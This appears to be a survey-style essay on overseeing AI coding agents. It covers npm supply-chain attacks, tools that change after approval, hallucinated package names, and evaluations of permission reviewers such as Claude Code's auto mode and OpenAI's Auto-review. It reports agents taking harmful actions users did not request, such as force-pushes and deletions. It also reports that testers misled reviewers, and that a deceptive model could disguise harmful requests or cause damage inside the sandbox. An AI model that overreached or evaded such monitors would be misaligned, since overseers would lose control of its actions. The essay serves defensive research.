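The first Shai-Hulud worm spread through npm in September 2025. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, reports that the worm compromised over 500 packages. It stole developers' credentials, logged in to npm as those developers and published infected versions of their other packages. In March 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of axios, a popular package for web requests, from its lead maintainer's account. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed these and similar attacks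 and concluded that none of the malicious releases carried provenance, although this is inferred for some of them. A gate that required provenance from the project's own workflow would have blocked such releases.

Later attackers exploited the release workflow itself. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages appeared on npm in six minutes on 11 May 2026. Their provenance was valid and named the right repository, workflow and branch. According to SLSA, the attacker had planted code in a cache, a store of files that different build jobs share. When the genuine release workflow loaded the cache, that code took the workflow's temporary identity and used it to publish the malicious versions.

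The security company StepSecurity described the malicious packages as having valid SLSA Build Level 3 provenance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*. SLSA replies that the signatures were valid but the platform didn't meet Level 3, which forbids both the shared cache and access to the signing identity. npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2. SLSA's reading of its own standard is convincing, but an overseer could easily have made StepSecurity's mistake, because the level depends on how the platform works, which the signature doesn't show. A check for the expected builder would have passed. The clue was that both workflow runs that published malicious packages had ended in failure, which standard SLSA tools don't check.

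L3 would not have stopped the next large attack, the ChainDrop worm, which began with a stolen maintainer account in August 2026. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes the security company Aikido's finding that the attackers put malicious files directly into the main branch of the source code and then made a new release, which received valid provenance. The build platform worked correctly, but the source code it built was malicious. Microsoft counted more than 400 affected packages. Aikido later counted at least 868, according to CPO Magazine's *Self-Propagating Malware ChainDrop Hits Over 400 NPM Packages*. Later that month, attackers published ten malicious versions of another package, all with valid provenance, according to Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026).

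The cases call for different evidence. In the table, the last column is an inference from how each attack worked.

| Case | Valid provenance from the project's workflow? | Would a clean rebuild from the public source differ? |
|---|---|---|
| XZ, 2024 | No | Yes |
| Shai-Hulud, September 2025 | No, in the reconstructed releases | Probably |
| axios, March 2026 | No | Probably |
| TanStack, May 2026 | Yes | Yes |
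| ChainDrop, August 2026 | Yes, for the first packages | No |

For ChainDrop, the useful evidence would have been about the source. A policy that accepted only reviewed commits would have rejected files added directly to the main branch, unless the stolen account could also turn off the review requirement or fake the approval.

The registry is another hidden component, since npm controls which workflow may publish which package. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) describes a flaw in that part of npm. A package's maintainers could not have fixed it, however careful they were.

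### How much the records help in practice

Provenance is still rare across whole registries. Solarin and colleagues found it on the latest release of 2.0% to 6.6% of packages, depending on the registry. It is much more common among actively maintained packages. In Santos-Grueiro's samples of npm packages with at least four releases since April 2024, 51.4% of the popular packages and 25.9% of the randomly chosen ones had provenance.

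Many harmless packages lack provenance, so a gate can't simply require it. The package manager pnpm offers a milder rule, which refuses a release only if its evidence is weaker than that of an earlier release of the same package. When Santos-Grueiro tested this rule on the latest versions of packages, it blocked 1.6% of 1,000 popular packages and 7.6% of 997 recently updated ones. Most of the failures among the popular packages came from a single release, semver 6.3.1, a security fix that a maintainer had published by hand.

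The rule can work only if a package's earlier releases had some evidence to compare with. In a census of 1,654 npm packages that attackers had compromised since April 2023, 17.5% had such releases. That figure depends heavily on a few large campaigns, and its 95% interval runs from 6.5% to 43.9%. Attackers also published 119 malicious versions through the projects' own approved workflows, and the rule would have flagged none of them.

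The axios attack shows why a more refined rule may not do better. The maintainers had published version 0.30.3 by hand, and the attacker published 0.30.4 from the same account. Neither release had provenance. pnpm's rule refused both, while a variant that compared each release only with others in the same series would have accepted both. The attacker had changed the account's email address, so the releases differed in that respect, but an attacker could leave the address unchanged.

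Refusing any release less than a day old would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases that Santos-Grueiro reconstructed, which had stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. The delay helps because somebody else discovers the problem in the meantime. But it also holds back urgent security fixes by a day, and it does little against a backdoor like the one in XZ, which went unnoticed for about a month.

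### Tools and skills that change after approval

Agents have their own dependencies, including tool servers and skills. A *tool server* gives an agent extra abilities, such as searching a company's files, usually through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). It supplies each tool's code and a description that the agent reads to decide when and how to use the tool. A *skill* is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Rewording a tool's description or a skill's instructions can therefore alter what the agent does, even if no code changes.

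An overseer who approves a tool server approves its code and descriptions as they are that day. If the agent is set to use the latest version, a different one may run tomorrow. This happened to users of dforge-mcp, an npm package containing a tool server. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* that an attacker used its maintainer's account for 105 minutes on 9 September 2026. The attacker changed the release workflow and published a malicious version, which remained the latest for about 36 minutes. Its provenance was valid and correctly named the attacker's commit. The security company CloudSEK investigated and found that the attacker had exploited no flaw in npm or GitHub. Anyone allowed to change the main branch could, in effect, publish a release.

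The malicious code ran when the tool server started, not during installation. ChainDrop's code usually ran during installation. The code in the AsyncAPI packages, which Microsoft (2026) found compromised in July, ran when another program loaded them. An overseer who sees an approved installation finish without trouble has therefore learned little about what the package will do later.

For a tool server or skill that runs on the user's own computer, the remedy is to record the digest of the code, instructions and descriptions at approval, and to ask again if any of them changes. A user who had pinned dforge-mcp to an earlier version this way would have kept running that version. When a server runs on someone else's computer, the agent receives the descriptions but never the code. The gate can detect a new description, but it can't detect that the operator has rewritten the program if the description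 stays the same.

There is little research on these problems. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveyed 39 papers and found four mainly about MCP and one about how people package skills and plug-ins. Rashidi argues that tools that change after approval belong with a broader problem, in which something changes after a gate checks it but before the agent uses it, but that researchers have studied the two separately. These figures don't measure how often approved tools change for the worse.

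### Package names that models invent

A language model sometimes recommends a package that doesn't exist. If an attacker notices the name and registers it, the next agent to suggest that name will install the attacker's code. The largest early study of this was *We Have a Package for You!* by Spracklen and colleagues, who generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models in 2024. At least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. When the researchers reran a selection of prompts ten times each, 43% of the invented names came up every time, which would make them easier for an attacker to predict. These models are long out of date, so the rates don't measure the problem's present size.

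Signed records offer little protection when an attacker publishes a package under an invented name. The package would have the right digest, a valid signature and accurate provenance from the attacker's own repository. The builder check normally compares that repository with the one the company expects, but an invented name has no genuine project behind it, so the company has no expected repository to compare. A gate that checks only whether a package with that name exists will approve it.

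The overseer needs to know why the agent chose this package. A list of packages the company already uses would catch an unfamiliar name. Asking the agent for documentation that recommends the package would also catch one, if the overseer checks that the documentation is real and doesn't come from the package's own page. Refusing very new packages would help for a while, but an attacker can register a name and wait.

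### Signed model weights

A model's *weights* are the numbers that determine its behaviour, and a company that runs a model itself downloads them as a set of files. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of a tool for signing these files. The tool computes a digest for each file, lists the digests in a manifest and signs the manifest, optionally through Sigstore. Anyone who downloads the model can then confirm that nobody has replaced or altered a file since the publisher signed the manifest.

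An overseer who doubts the publisher of ordinary software can read the source code or rebuild the package. But nobody can work out a model's behaviour by reading the billions of numbers in its weights, and rebuilding them would mean repeating the training, which is extremely expensive and rarely gives exactly the same numbers twice. If someone tampered with the training data before the publisher signed the weights, the signature would still be valid.

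Most companies use models that run on the provider's computers, so they never receive a file to check. A company may carefully test an automated reviewer for its approval gate, but if the provider later replaces the model behind the same name, the company has no digest that would reveal the change.

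## How well do people and automated reviewers judge what they are shown?

The natural baseline for testing an automated reviewer is the person who would otherwise answer the prompts. Anthropic made this comparison before it changed the default in Claude Code to *auto mode*, in which an automated reviewer replaces most permission prompts.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

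The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only six that it allowed. The other numbers in the table follow from these by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |

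Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, or 89.6%, so adding the tester to auto mode would have made almost no difference. Testers also became less careful as sessions went on, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

The danger in this experiment was visible in the text of the prompt, so testers who missed it had overlooked or misjudged something they were shown. The experiment doesn't show how well people or automated reviewers can judge hidden effects. For example, someone could refuse every planted command and still not know which database "clean.sh staging" would change.

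The testers also had nothing at stake, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment mattered. A developer protecting a live database might do better. Anthropic, which sells the product, does not report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in this experiment. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but notes that it still missed 11%. He asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

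### Approval rates in ordinary use

Outside the experiment, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Users of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, approved 97.1% of requests over one week of command-line sessions (Giri and Raina, 2026, *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*).

Most requests are harmless, so these approval rates don't show that users are careless. If one command in a thousand would do damage, a perfect overseer would approve 99.9% of commands. OpenAI's automated reviewer, which doesn't get tired, approves about 99%. The testers' decline from 17% to 5% is much better evidence of fading attention.

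Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. They probably do, since a plan describes the work in terms users can compare with what they wanted. But plans may also be wrong more often, and users can reject a plan just to ask for a change. So we can't infer from the 39% rejection rate how many users would notice that a plan conflicts with a rule in another team's wiki.

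*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. When asked why they interrupt an agent, 65% said it had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. This fits the difference between plans and permission prompts, because a wrong direction is easiest to see in a plan.

The survey also asked how often developers approved seven kinds of action without looking closely, and 64% often did so for at least one kind. The figure was 61% among the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reading the code doesn't replace reading the request, since a command can delete data without leaving any trace in the code.

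Developers who knew about the risks of agents were more likely to approve actions without close review. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often did so for at least one kind of action, compared with 43% of other developers. The gap remained after Wu, Wermke and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who inspected diffs reported reviewing four kinds of action more closely, including destructive commands. The researchers suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

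All of this data is self-reported by volunteers who don't represent developers in general, and none of it shows cause and effect. People may also disagree about what counts as "close review". But the survey didn't come from a company with a product to sell, and its results agree with the vendors' usage data.

Many users turn off permission checks, so for them an automated reviewer would add review where there is currently none. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with these checks off, according to Anthropic, and the figure for Kiro's command-line sessions is 13.4%.

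Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions flagged by its safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded severity, and an action counted as serious if it was at least as bad as damaging a production database. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have given the agent different work in each. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often either mode leads to harm across all sessions.

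### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

According to Anthropic, auto mode works as follows:

1. Tools that only read or search run immediately, as does anything covered by a narrow rule the user has set. Auto mode suspends rules that would allow arbitrary code, such as one permitting every Python command.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run without review, because the user can inspect them later through version control.
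3. Everything else goes to a classifier, a separate model that gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. This includes shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.
4. If the quick answer is to block, the classifier considers the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding.
5. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to decide. If nobody is there to ask, the program stops.

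The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own prose or the output of its tools. Its instructions are to judge what an action will really do, including any script the agent wrote earlier. It can read clean.sh if the agent wrote the script during the session, because the text is in a tool call, but not if the script was already in the project and the agent only opened it, because the contents then came back as tool output.

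In March 2026, Anthropic published results for three sets of actions.

| Test | Quick answer alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Blocked 8.5% of harmless actions | Blocked 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Missed 6.6% | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | Missed 1.8% | Missed 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more of the dangerous actions through. The 17% is about nine of the 52 actions, so the true rate for similar cases could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The sample therefore leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, which probably includes the cases where the harm was hardest to see.

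Whether a reviewer that misses 17% is good enough depends on how risky the commands are. With the stakes in the earlier cleanup example and no false alarms, this reviewer raises the average value of approving from zero to 0.83 units if the chance of harm is 1 in 1,000. If the chance is 1 in 100, its 83% detection rate is below the 90% needed to do better than refusing everything. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

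In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For example, a user asked the agent to clean up a pull request, and the classifier took this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the history on the shared server. Wang and colleagues argue that a better model can't close some of these gaps, because the user never stated the limit that the action would cross. A person approving their own agent's action has an advantage here if they are paying attention.

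Two outside tests produced much worse results. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests in which the user's goal was clear but the exact target, scope or risk was not. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions it should have blocked. More than a third of the actions that changed something never reached the classifier because they were edits to project files. Even among the 160 actions the classifier did judge, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues made the requests ambiguous on purpose and tested a spring version that has since been improved, and they say their figure doesn't contradict Anthropic's. But their results show a weakness in the second step. Being able to reverse an edit is little help once another program has acted on the file, and a lot can depend on one file, as with Grigorev's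 Terraform state file.

Wu and colleagues, who study approval based on a command's observed effects, ran the other test on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command starts a tool that deletes or overwrites a file it shouldn't. With auto mode, 62.7% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% with no approval. The classifier ran on an OpenAI model instead of Anthropic's own, so the test doesn't measure the product as Anthropic supplies it. The researchers were also comparing auto mode with a system they had built. Still, the result is what one would expect when nothing in the command reveals the harm, a situation the 1,053-tester experiment left out.

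### Checks on delegated work

An agent can pass part of its task to a sub-agent, which works on its own and reports back. The main agent's instructions to the sub-agent take the place of the user's messages. If the main agent tells the sub-agent to delete some old branches, the deletion looks fully authorised to a classifier watching only that sub-agent.

Auto mode therefore checks the instruction before the sub-agent starts, when the classifier can still compare it with what the user asked for and refuse the delegation. The sub-agent's own actions then go through the normal process. When the sub-agent finishes, the classifier reviews its full list of actions, in case something the sub-agent read while working caused it to stray from its task.

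If that last check finds a problem, auto mode adds a warning to the results but still passes them on. The actions have already happened by then, so the warning can only affect what the main agent does next.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

In Codex's default sandbox, the agent can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands without asking, but it has no network access. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe what happens when it needs to do more:

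1. The agent asks to run a particular action outside the sandbox.
2. A second agent, running on a separate model call, considers the user's intent, the surroundings, the security policy and the likely impact.
3. If it approves, the action runs. If it refuses, the first agent receives the reason and can try something safer.
4. Repeated refusals stop the session.

OpenAI gives the example of 10,000 actions from its internal use. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. Auto-review approved 713 of the remaining 720 and refused seven. After those refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Manual approval would have prompted the user 720 times.

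OpenAI tested Auto-review on synthetic cases of overreach, such as unintended data transfers or irreversible operations, because dangerous actions were rare in its own traffic. Auto-review caught 90.3% of them. This doesn't show that it is better than auto mode, because Anthropic tested auto mode on different cases. Auto-review also approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. OpenAI treats that as a measure of convenience, which seems right, because some users may have approved requests without reading them, so agreeing with them doesn't show that the approvals were correct.

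Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review does not guarantee security, since testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands. They also say that it can't be relied on against a model that is deliberately hiding its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look innocent, or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check actions.

Kiro's new reviewer, launched in November 2026, allows actions it considers safe, blocks those it considers unsafe, and asks the user when it can't decide. In a week of internal use at Amazon, it decided about 97% of the actions it reviewed without involving the user further, passed about 2% to the user and blocked fewer than 1%. Giri and Raina don't report how many dangerous actions it missed or how carefully users answer the rarer questions it asks, although the design depends on careful answers.

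| | Auto mode | Auto-review | Kiro's "Approve for me" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without the reviewer | Reading, edits in the project, actions under narrow user rules | Everything the sandbox allows | Actions that the user's rules already allow |
| Goes to the reviewer | Most other actions | Requests to act outside the sandbox | Actions that no rule covers |
| Vendor's result on overreach | Missed 17% of 52 real cases | Caught 90.3% of synthetic cases | None in the launch announcement |

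### When more context helps a reviewer

Anthropic's results seem to conflict on how much a reviewer should see. In work published in March, including the agent's prose and tool output made the classifier worse at judging overreach. Anthropic later strengthened the classifier mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a repository is public or private before code goes there, and whether there is unsaved work before a command that could discard it. Its miss rate on synthetic attacks written by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

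One explanation is that the two kinds of context come from different sources. If an agent writes, "I checked, and 'staging' is the test database," it may be mistaken, and its own action is under review. A gate that looks up the address itself doesn't have to rely on the agent's account. Tool output falls between the two, since it may be accurate, but the agent chose which tool to run and when, and the output can contain planted instructions. Anthropic gives similar reasons for removing both the agent's statements and tool output.

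Anthropic's results fit this explanation but don't test it. The March comparison added prose and tool output together, so it can't show which of them caused the problem. Anthropic suspects that length was partly responsible, because a shorter record is easier to read. The later version also added new rules about handling sensitive data, and Apollo's attacks differ from the March test.

Wu and colleagues came closer to testing this directly by keeping the approver model the same and varying what it read. The last column shows the approver's false alarms on the harmless twins described earlier.

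| What the approver read | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command alone | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full dialogue, including tool output | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Full dialogue and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Full dialogue and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The dialogue made the approver more suspicious in general, so it blocked more harmless commands as well as more harmful ones. A record of what the command had done let the approver tell the two apart. When the approver had that record, adding the dialogue raised the number of tasks with harmful outcomes from one to eight out of 102. This supports the idea that the agent's side of the conversation can mislead a reviewer, though each version ran only once per task, so chance may account for some of the difference.

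The source of a fact isn't the only thing that matters. A model predicted each command's effects by reading the command and the files it referred to, without relying on the agent's description. The approver still blocked 61.8% of the safe twins, because the predictions left it unsure what would happen. Context helps when it separates a harmful situation from a harmless one, as the earlier argument about identical views implies. For example, the state of a repository shows whether a command that discards unsaved work would destroy anything.

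The best explanation is therefore that useful context both bears directly on whether the action is harmful and is hard for the agent to distort. None of these experiments gave a reviewer the same fact from the agent and then from the gate, so nobody has measured how much being hard to distort adds.

The user's words are an exception, because the gate has no other source for them. Anthropic also tried a classifier that received only tool calls. It missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions the user had clearly requested.

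### Reviewing code with the whole repository

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 as reviewers of recent changes to popular open-source projects. Given only the diff, the model found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. When it could read the whole repository and run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training the model specifically for code review improved the results further.

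OpenAI was testing its own product. It also added the abilities to read more and to run code at the same time, so the comparison doesn't show which one caused the improvement. Running code can show behavior that a reviewer could only try to predict from reading it.

*Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* (2026) finds that reviewers often need more than the diff, but that combining more kinds of added context does not always improve their reviews. It tests adding the lines around the change, definitions that the change uses, and similar code from elsewhere. *AACR-Bench* (2026) gives a likely reason. In some of its failed reviews, a search tool had retrieved code that had little to do with the problem, and the reviewer reliably caught only what was visible in the diff, such as spelling and style errors. The paper favours agents that look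 up code as they need it.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can replace human reviewers, partly because an agent can consider the full file, tests, history and documentation together, while a person reads a diff. This is a real advantage over how people usually review code, but much of what decided the cases described earlier, such as the missing update on Knight's eighth server, wasn't in any repository.

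AI coding tools can also cause side effects outside the repository while preparing a change. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) points out that a tool without a proper sandbox can install packages or run commands, which has no equivalent in ordinary review between colleagues.

OpenAI reports that programmers changed their code after 52.7% of its automated reviewer's comments. Many comments were therefore useful, but the figure doesn't measure how many problems the reviewer missed. One OpenAI test measured misses among problems that people had already confirmed. When the reviewer had less time to think, its performance fell faster on code written by Codex than on code written by people. The test couldn't include problems that nobody had found. OpenAI also warns that teams may start to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

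### Experts who adopt the agent's argument

Auto mode can remove the agent's prose before its classifier reads anything, but a person working with an agent reads that prose as they work. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) presents a randomised trial of how much reading it affects experts. *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports the trial in full.

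In *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026), fifty professional analysts used Claude Code to study whether an advisory programme had helped the members of a fictional farming cooperative. They had to make four choices about the analysis, each with two defensible options, such as measuring crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost. They then had to recommend whether to expand the programme or end it.

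For each choice, a coin toss determined which option the agent would favour, and the analysts didn't know this. The agent's hidden instructions were to make an honest case, leave the data alone and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time on the four analytical choices, when chance would give 50%. The agent's preference also made people 53 percentage points more likely to abandon a side they had already taken. When they explained their decisions afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

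The trial suggests that an overseer's agreement may add little independent evidence when the agent has already argued for one option. It doesn't show that experts would accept a bad plan, because both options were reasonable. But if the agent has overlooked a hidden component, an overseer who adopts its reasoning will probably overlook it too. The overseer's written explanation may not reveal that the reasoning came from the agent, since most analysts in the trial gave the agent's reasons as their own.

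Anthropic ran the study on its own product, but the result is unflattering, so bias in the product's favour is less of a concern. The sample was small, and KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The evidence that the agent influenced the final recommendation is also weaker than the evidence that it influenced the analytical choices. The agent's preference shifted decisions on the recommendation by an estimated 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

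## Can the approver see the effects before they become permanent?

An overseer who can see what an action has changed doesn't have to rely on the agent's argument or guess what the command will do. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, the approver could tell dangerous commands from their safe counterparts because of a record of observed effects.

An *effect* is a change that an action leaves behind, such as a deleted record, and the *commit* is the moment when that change becomes permanent or visible outside the system. Chen and colleagues point out that early checks can prevent damage, while later checks can examine more of what the action did but may come too late. One way to avoid this tradeoff is to run the action where its effects are still reversible and inspect them before committing them. Chen and colleagues' system, Cordon, does this for several steps together.

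### Valid commands with unexpected effects

Checking the command itself takes little effort and catches some mistakes. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested a program that checks shell commands for broken syntax, missing programs and nonexistent options before they run. On 9,930 commands, it caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. But "clean.sh staging" is a valid command in all sixteen situations described earlier, so this kind of check would not identify the situations in which running it does harm.

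Even a precise instruction can have the wrong effect. Some agents specify an edit by line number, such as "replace line 40". If someone adds a line higher up in the file, the same instruction changes the wrong line. In Althoubi's benchmark, a one-line shift corrupted 99.1% of files edited this way, with no error message. An overseer who saw the resulting file might notice the mistake.

In *Beyond Approved Actions*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 38 pairs of tasks to measure the limits of judging requests. The information available before the run was identical within each pair, but one version had a hidden extra effect. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol let eight of the 38 requests through and held back the other 30, either refusing them or passing them on. It therefore stopped 30 hidden effects but also held up 30 harmless tasks. A better model could not have avoided this trade-off, because the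 two versions looked the same before the run. A check on what had actually changed distinguished the two versions in all 38 pairs.

### Five previews of clean.sh

In a *dry run*, a program reports what it would do without doing it. If clean.sh had a dry-run mode and printed "would delete 4,812 orders from the live database", the overseer would know to refuse. But someone has to write that mode, and its report is reliable only if the dry run follows the same logic as the real run. A dry run that only counts the orders also wouldn't show whether the agent's credential allows deleting them.

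Infrastructure tools often have a built-in preview. Terraform's plan step reads the current state of existing servers, databases and other resources, compares it with the written configuration and lists the changes needed to make them match, according to *terraform plan command*, documentation from Terraform's maker, HashiCorp. A list like this would probably have stopped Grigorev. It would reveal little about the effects of clean.sh, because Terraform manages databases but not the records inside them.

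For commands without a dry run, an overseer can run the command in a copy of the workspace and discard the copy afterwards. *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try* (Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues) describes a Linux tool called `try` that does this without duplicating every file. The command reads the real files through an overlay. If it changes a file, the new version goes into a separate folder, and if it deletes one, a marker in that folder hides the original. When the command finishes, `try` lists the changes, and the user applies all, some or none of them.

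In one of their examples, which closely resembles clean.sh, a language model writes a script to tidy the folder that contains it. When a user starts the script from certain locations, it fails to find its folder and deletes everything the user has permission to delete. With try, the user sees a list that begins with the main system folders and can discard the changes.

The same tool could be misleading for clean.sh, whose records are in a database. By default, try leaves the network on, so if the database is on another server, the script could delete real orders while try reported no changed files. With the network off, the script would fail to connect, and try would still report no changed files. An engineer could run the script on a copy of the test database to see which records it deletes. But the engineer has to point "staging" at the copy for that test, so the result doesn't show where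 "staging" normally points.

Holding the changes in a database *transaction* works better. They stay provisional until someone commits them, and a *rollback* before then undoes them all. An approval gate could run clean.sh inside a transaction, check what it has deleted, and then commit or roll back. The gate has to control the commit, because a script that commits its own changes makes them permanent before the gate can check them.

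| Preview | What the script does | Where "staging" points | What the credential permits | What the nightly job uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry run | Yes, if the author wrote it correctly | Yes, if the report names the database | Not necessarily | No |
| Terraform plan | No | Only if Terraform manages that setting | Only if Terraform manages it | No |
| File overlay | Only its changes to files | No | No | No |
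| Copy of the test database | Yes, on the copied records | No | No | No |
| Held transaction | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the deletions it attempts | No |

With only a held transaction to go on, an overseer could soundly allow the command in eight of the ten harmless situations. It would have to refuse the command in the four situations where customers' orders disappear and the four where the script empties the test database. Two of those last four are harmless because the nightly job uses the archive, but the overseer can't tell from the transaction what a later job will read.

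### EffectMatch and invoice 4711

Zhang and colleagues built EffectMatch to compare an action's effects with what an application approved. In their main example, a company's application approves changing invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid", and an agent writes the database command. The update also sets off a *trigger*, a rule the database runs automatically when certain data change, which writes a notification to another table. The command reports success and the invoice shows the right status, but neither reveals the notification.

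EffectMatch works with two lists. The *approved outcome*, *A*, contains the lasting changes that the application accepts, fixed before the run. The *observed outcome*, *E*, contains the lasting changes that the run made within the area EffectMatch monitors. Order doesn't matter in either list, but repetition does, so paying an invoice twice is different from paying it once. Here:

- *A* = {invoice 4711: pending → paid}
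- *E* = {invoice 4711: pending → paid; new notification about invoice 4711}

The comparison has three possible verdicts:

- **Exact:** *E* is complete and equals *A*.
- **Diverged:** *E* is complete and differs from *A*, because a change is extra, missing or wrong.
- **Indeterminate:** EffectMatch can't establish that *E* is complete.

The invoice run has diverged. Both changes are still in an open transaction, so EffectMatch rolls them back, leaving the invoice pending and the notifications table empty. It also saves the rejection so that later tasks don't start just because the command reported success.

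The notification might have been harmless, but EffectMatch only tests whether the changes match the approval, so an application that wants the notification has to list it in *A*. Counting the writes to each table is enough to reveal the notification, but it would miss a wrong name in an import of 200 customers. EffectMatch can also compare the values.

The agent is not allowed to supply either list. If it derived *A* from its own command, any misunderstanding in the command would become part of the approval. If it reported *E*, it could omit the notification because the command's response didn't mention it. The application or the person who owns the task therefore supplies *A*, and *E* comes from records kept at the database. EffectMatch makes any postponed triggers run before it reads those records, so that *E* includes their changes.

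Each approval covers one run. EffectMatch ties it to the approver, the current state of the task, the version of the plan, an expiry time and a single-use identifier. If someone blocks the vendor after the approval, the recorded state no longer matches and the approval is invalid. EffectMatch uses up the identifier before making any change, so a retry after a crash can't pay the invoice again under the old approval. A separate permit covers only the result EffectMatch has checked, so no one can substitute a result that marks the invoice "cancelled".

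All this depends on *E* being complete. Before the run, EffectMatch checks that every route by which the agent's database account could cause a lasting change is either recorded or blocked. In the example, EffectMatch records writes to both tables, including those made by the trigger, and the deployment blocks network access. If any route is neither recorded nor blocked, such as an unregistered function or a link to another database, EffectMatch does not start. Otherwise, a change could occur through that route without appearing in *E*, and a diverged run would look exact.

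### Results with planted faults

The largest test used 206 public tasks in shopping, customer support and travel. Zhang and colleagues ran each task three times normally, three with a change omitted and three with a change repeated. They compared EffectMatch with direct execution and with a simpler safeguard that discards the work if any tool reports an error.

| Outcome in 618 runs | Direct execution | Discard after a tool error | EffectMatch |
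|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final state, no planted fault | 618 | 597 | 618 |
| Wrong result saved after an omitted change | 354 | 138 | 0 |
| Wrong result saved after a repeated change | 138 | 138 | 0 |

Many planted faults did not change the final state, and EffectMatch allowed those runs. The simpler safeguard blocked 21 correct results because the agent had hit an error, even though it then recovered.

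For these 206 tasks, *A* came from a saved successful run. The test therefore shows that EffectMatch can compare an outcome with the right answer, but not that anyone could have supplied that answer beforehand. In a smaller test of 12 tasks, Zhang and colleagues worked out each approved outcome in advance from the customer's request, the initial data and the business rules. EffectMatch saved the correct result in all 36 clean runs and rejected the wrong result in all 39 combinations of task and fault, each repeated three times. When the researchers switched off the comparison, all 117 wrong results went through.

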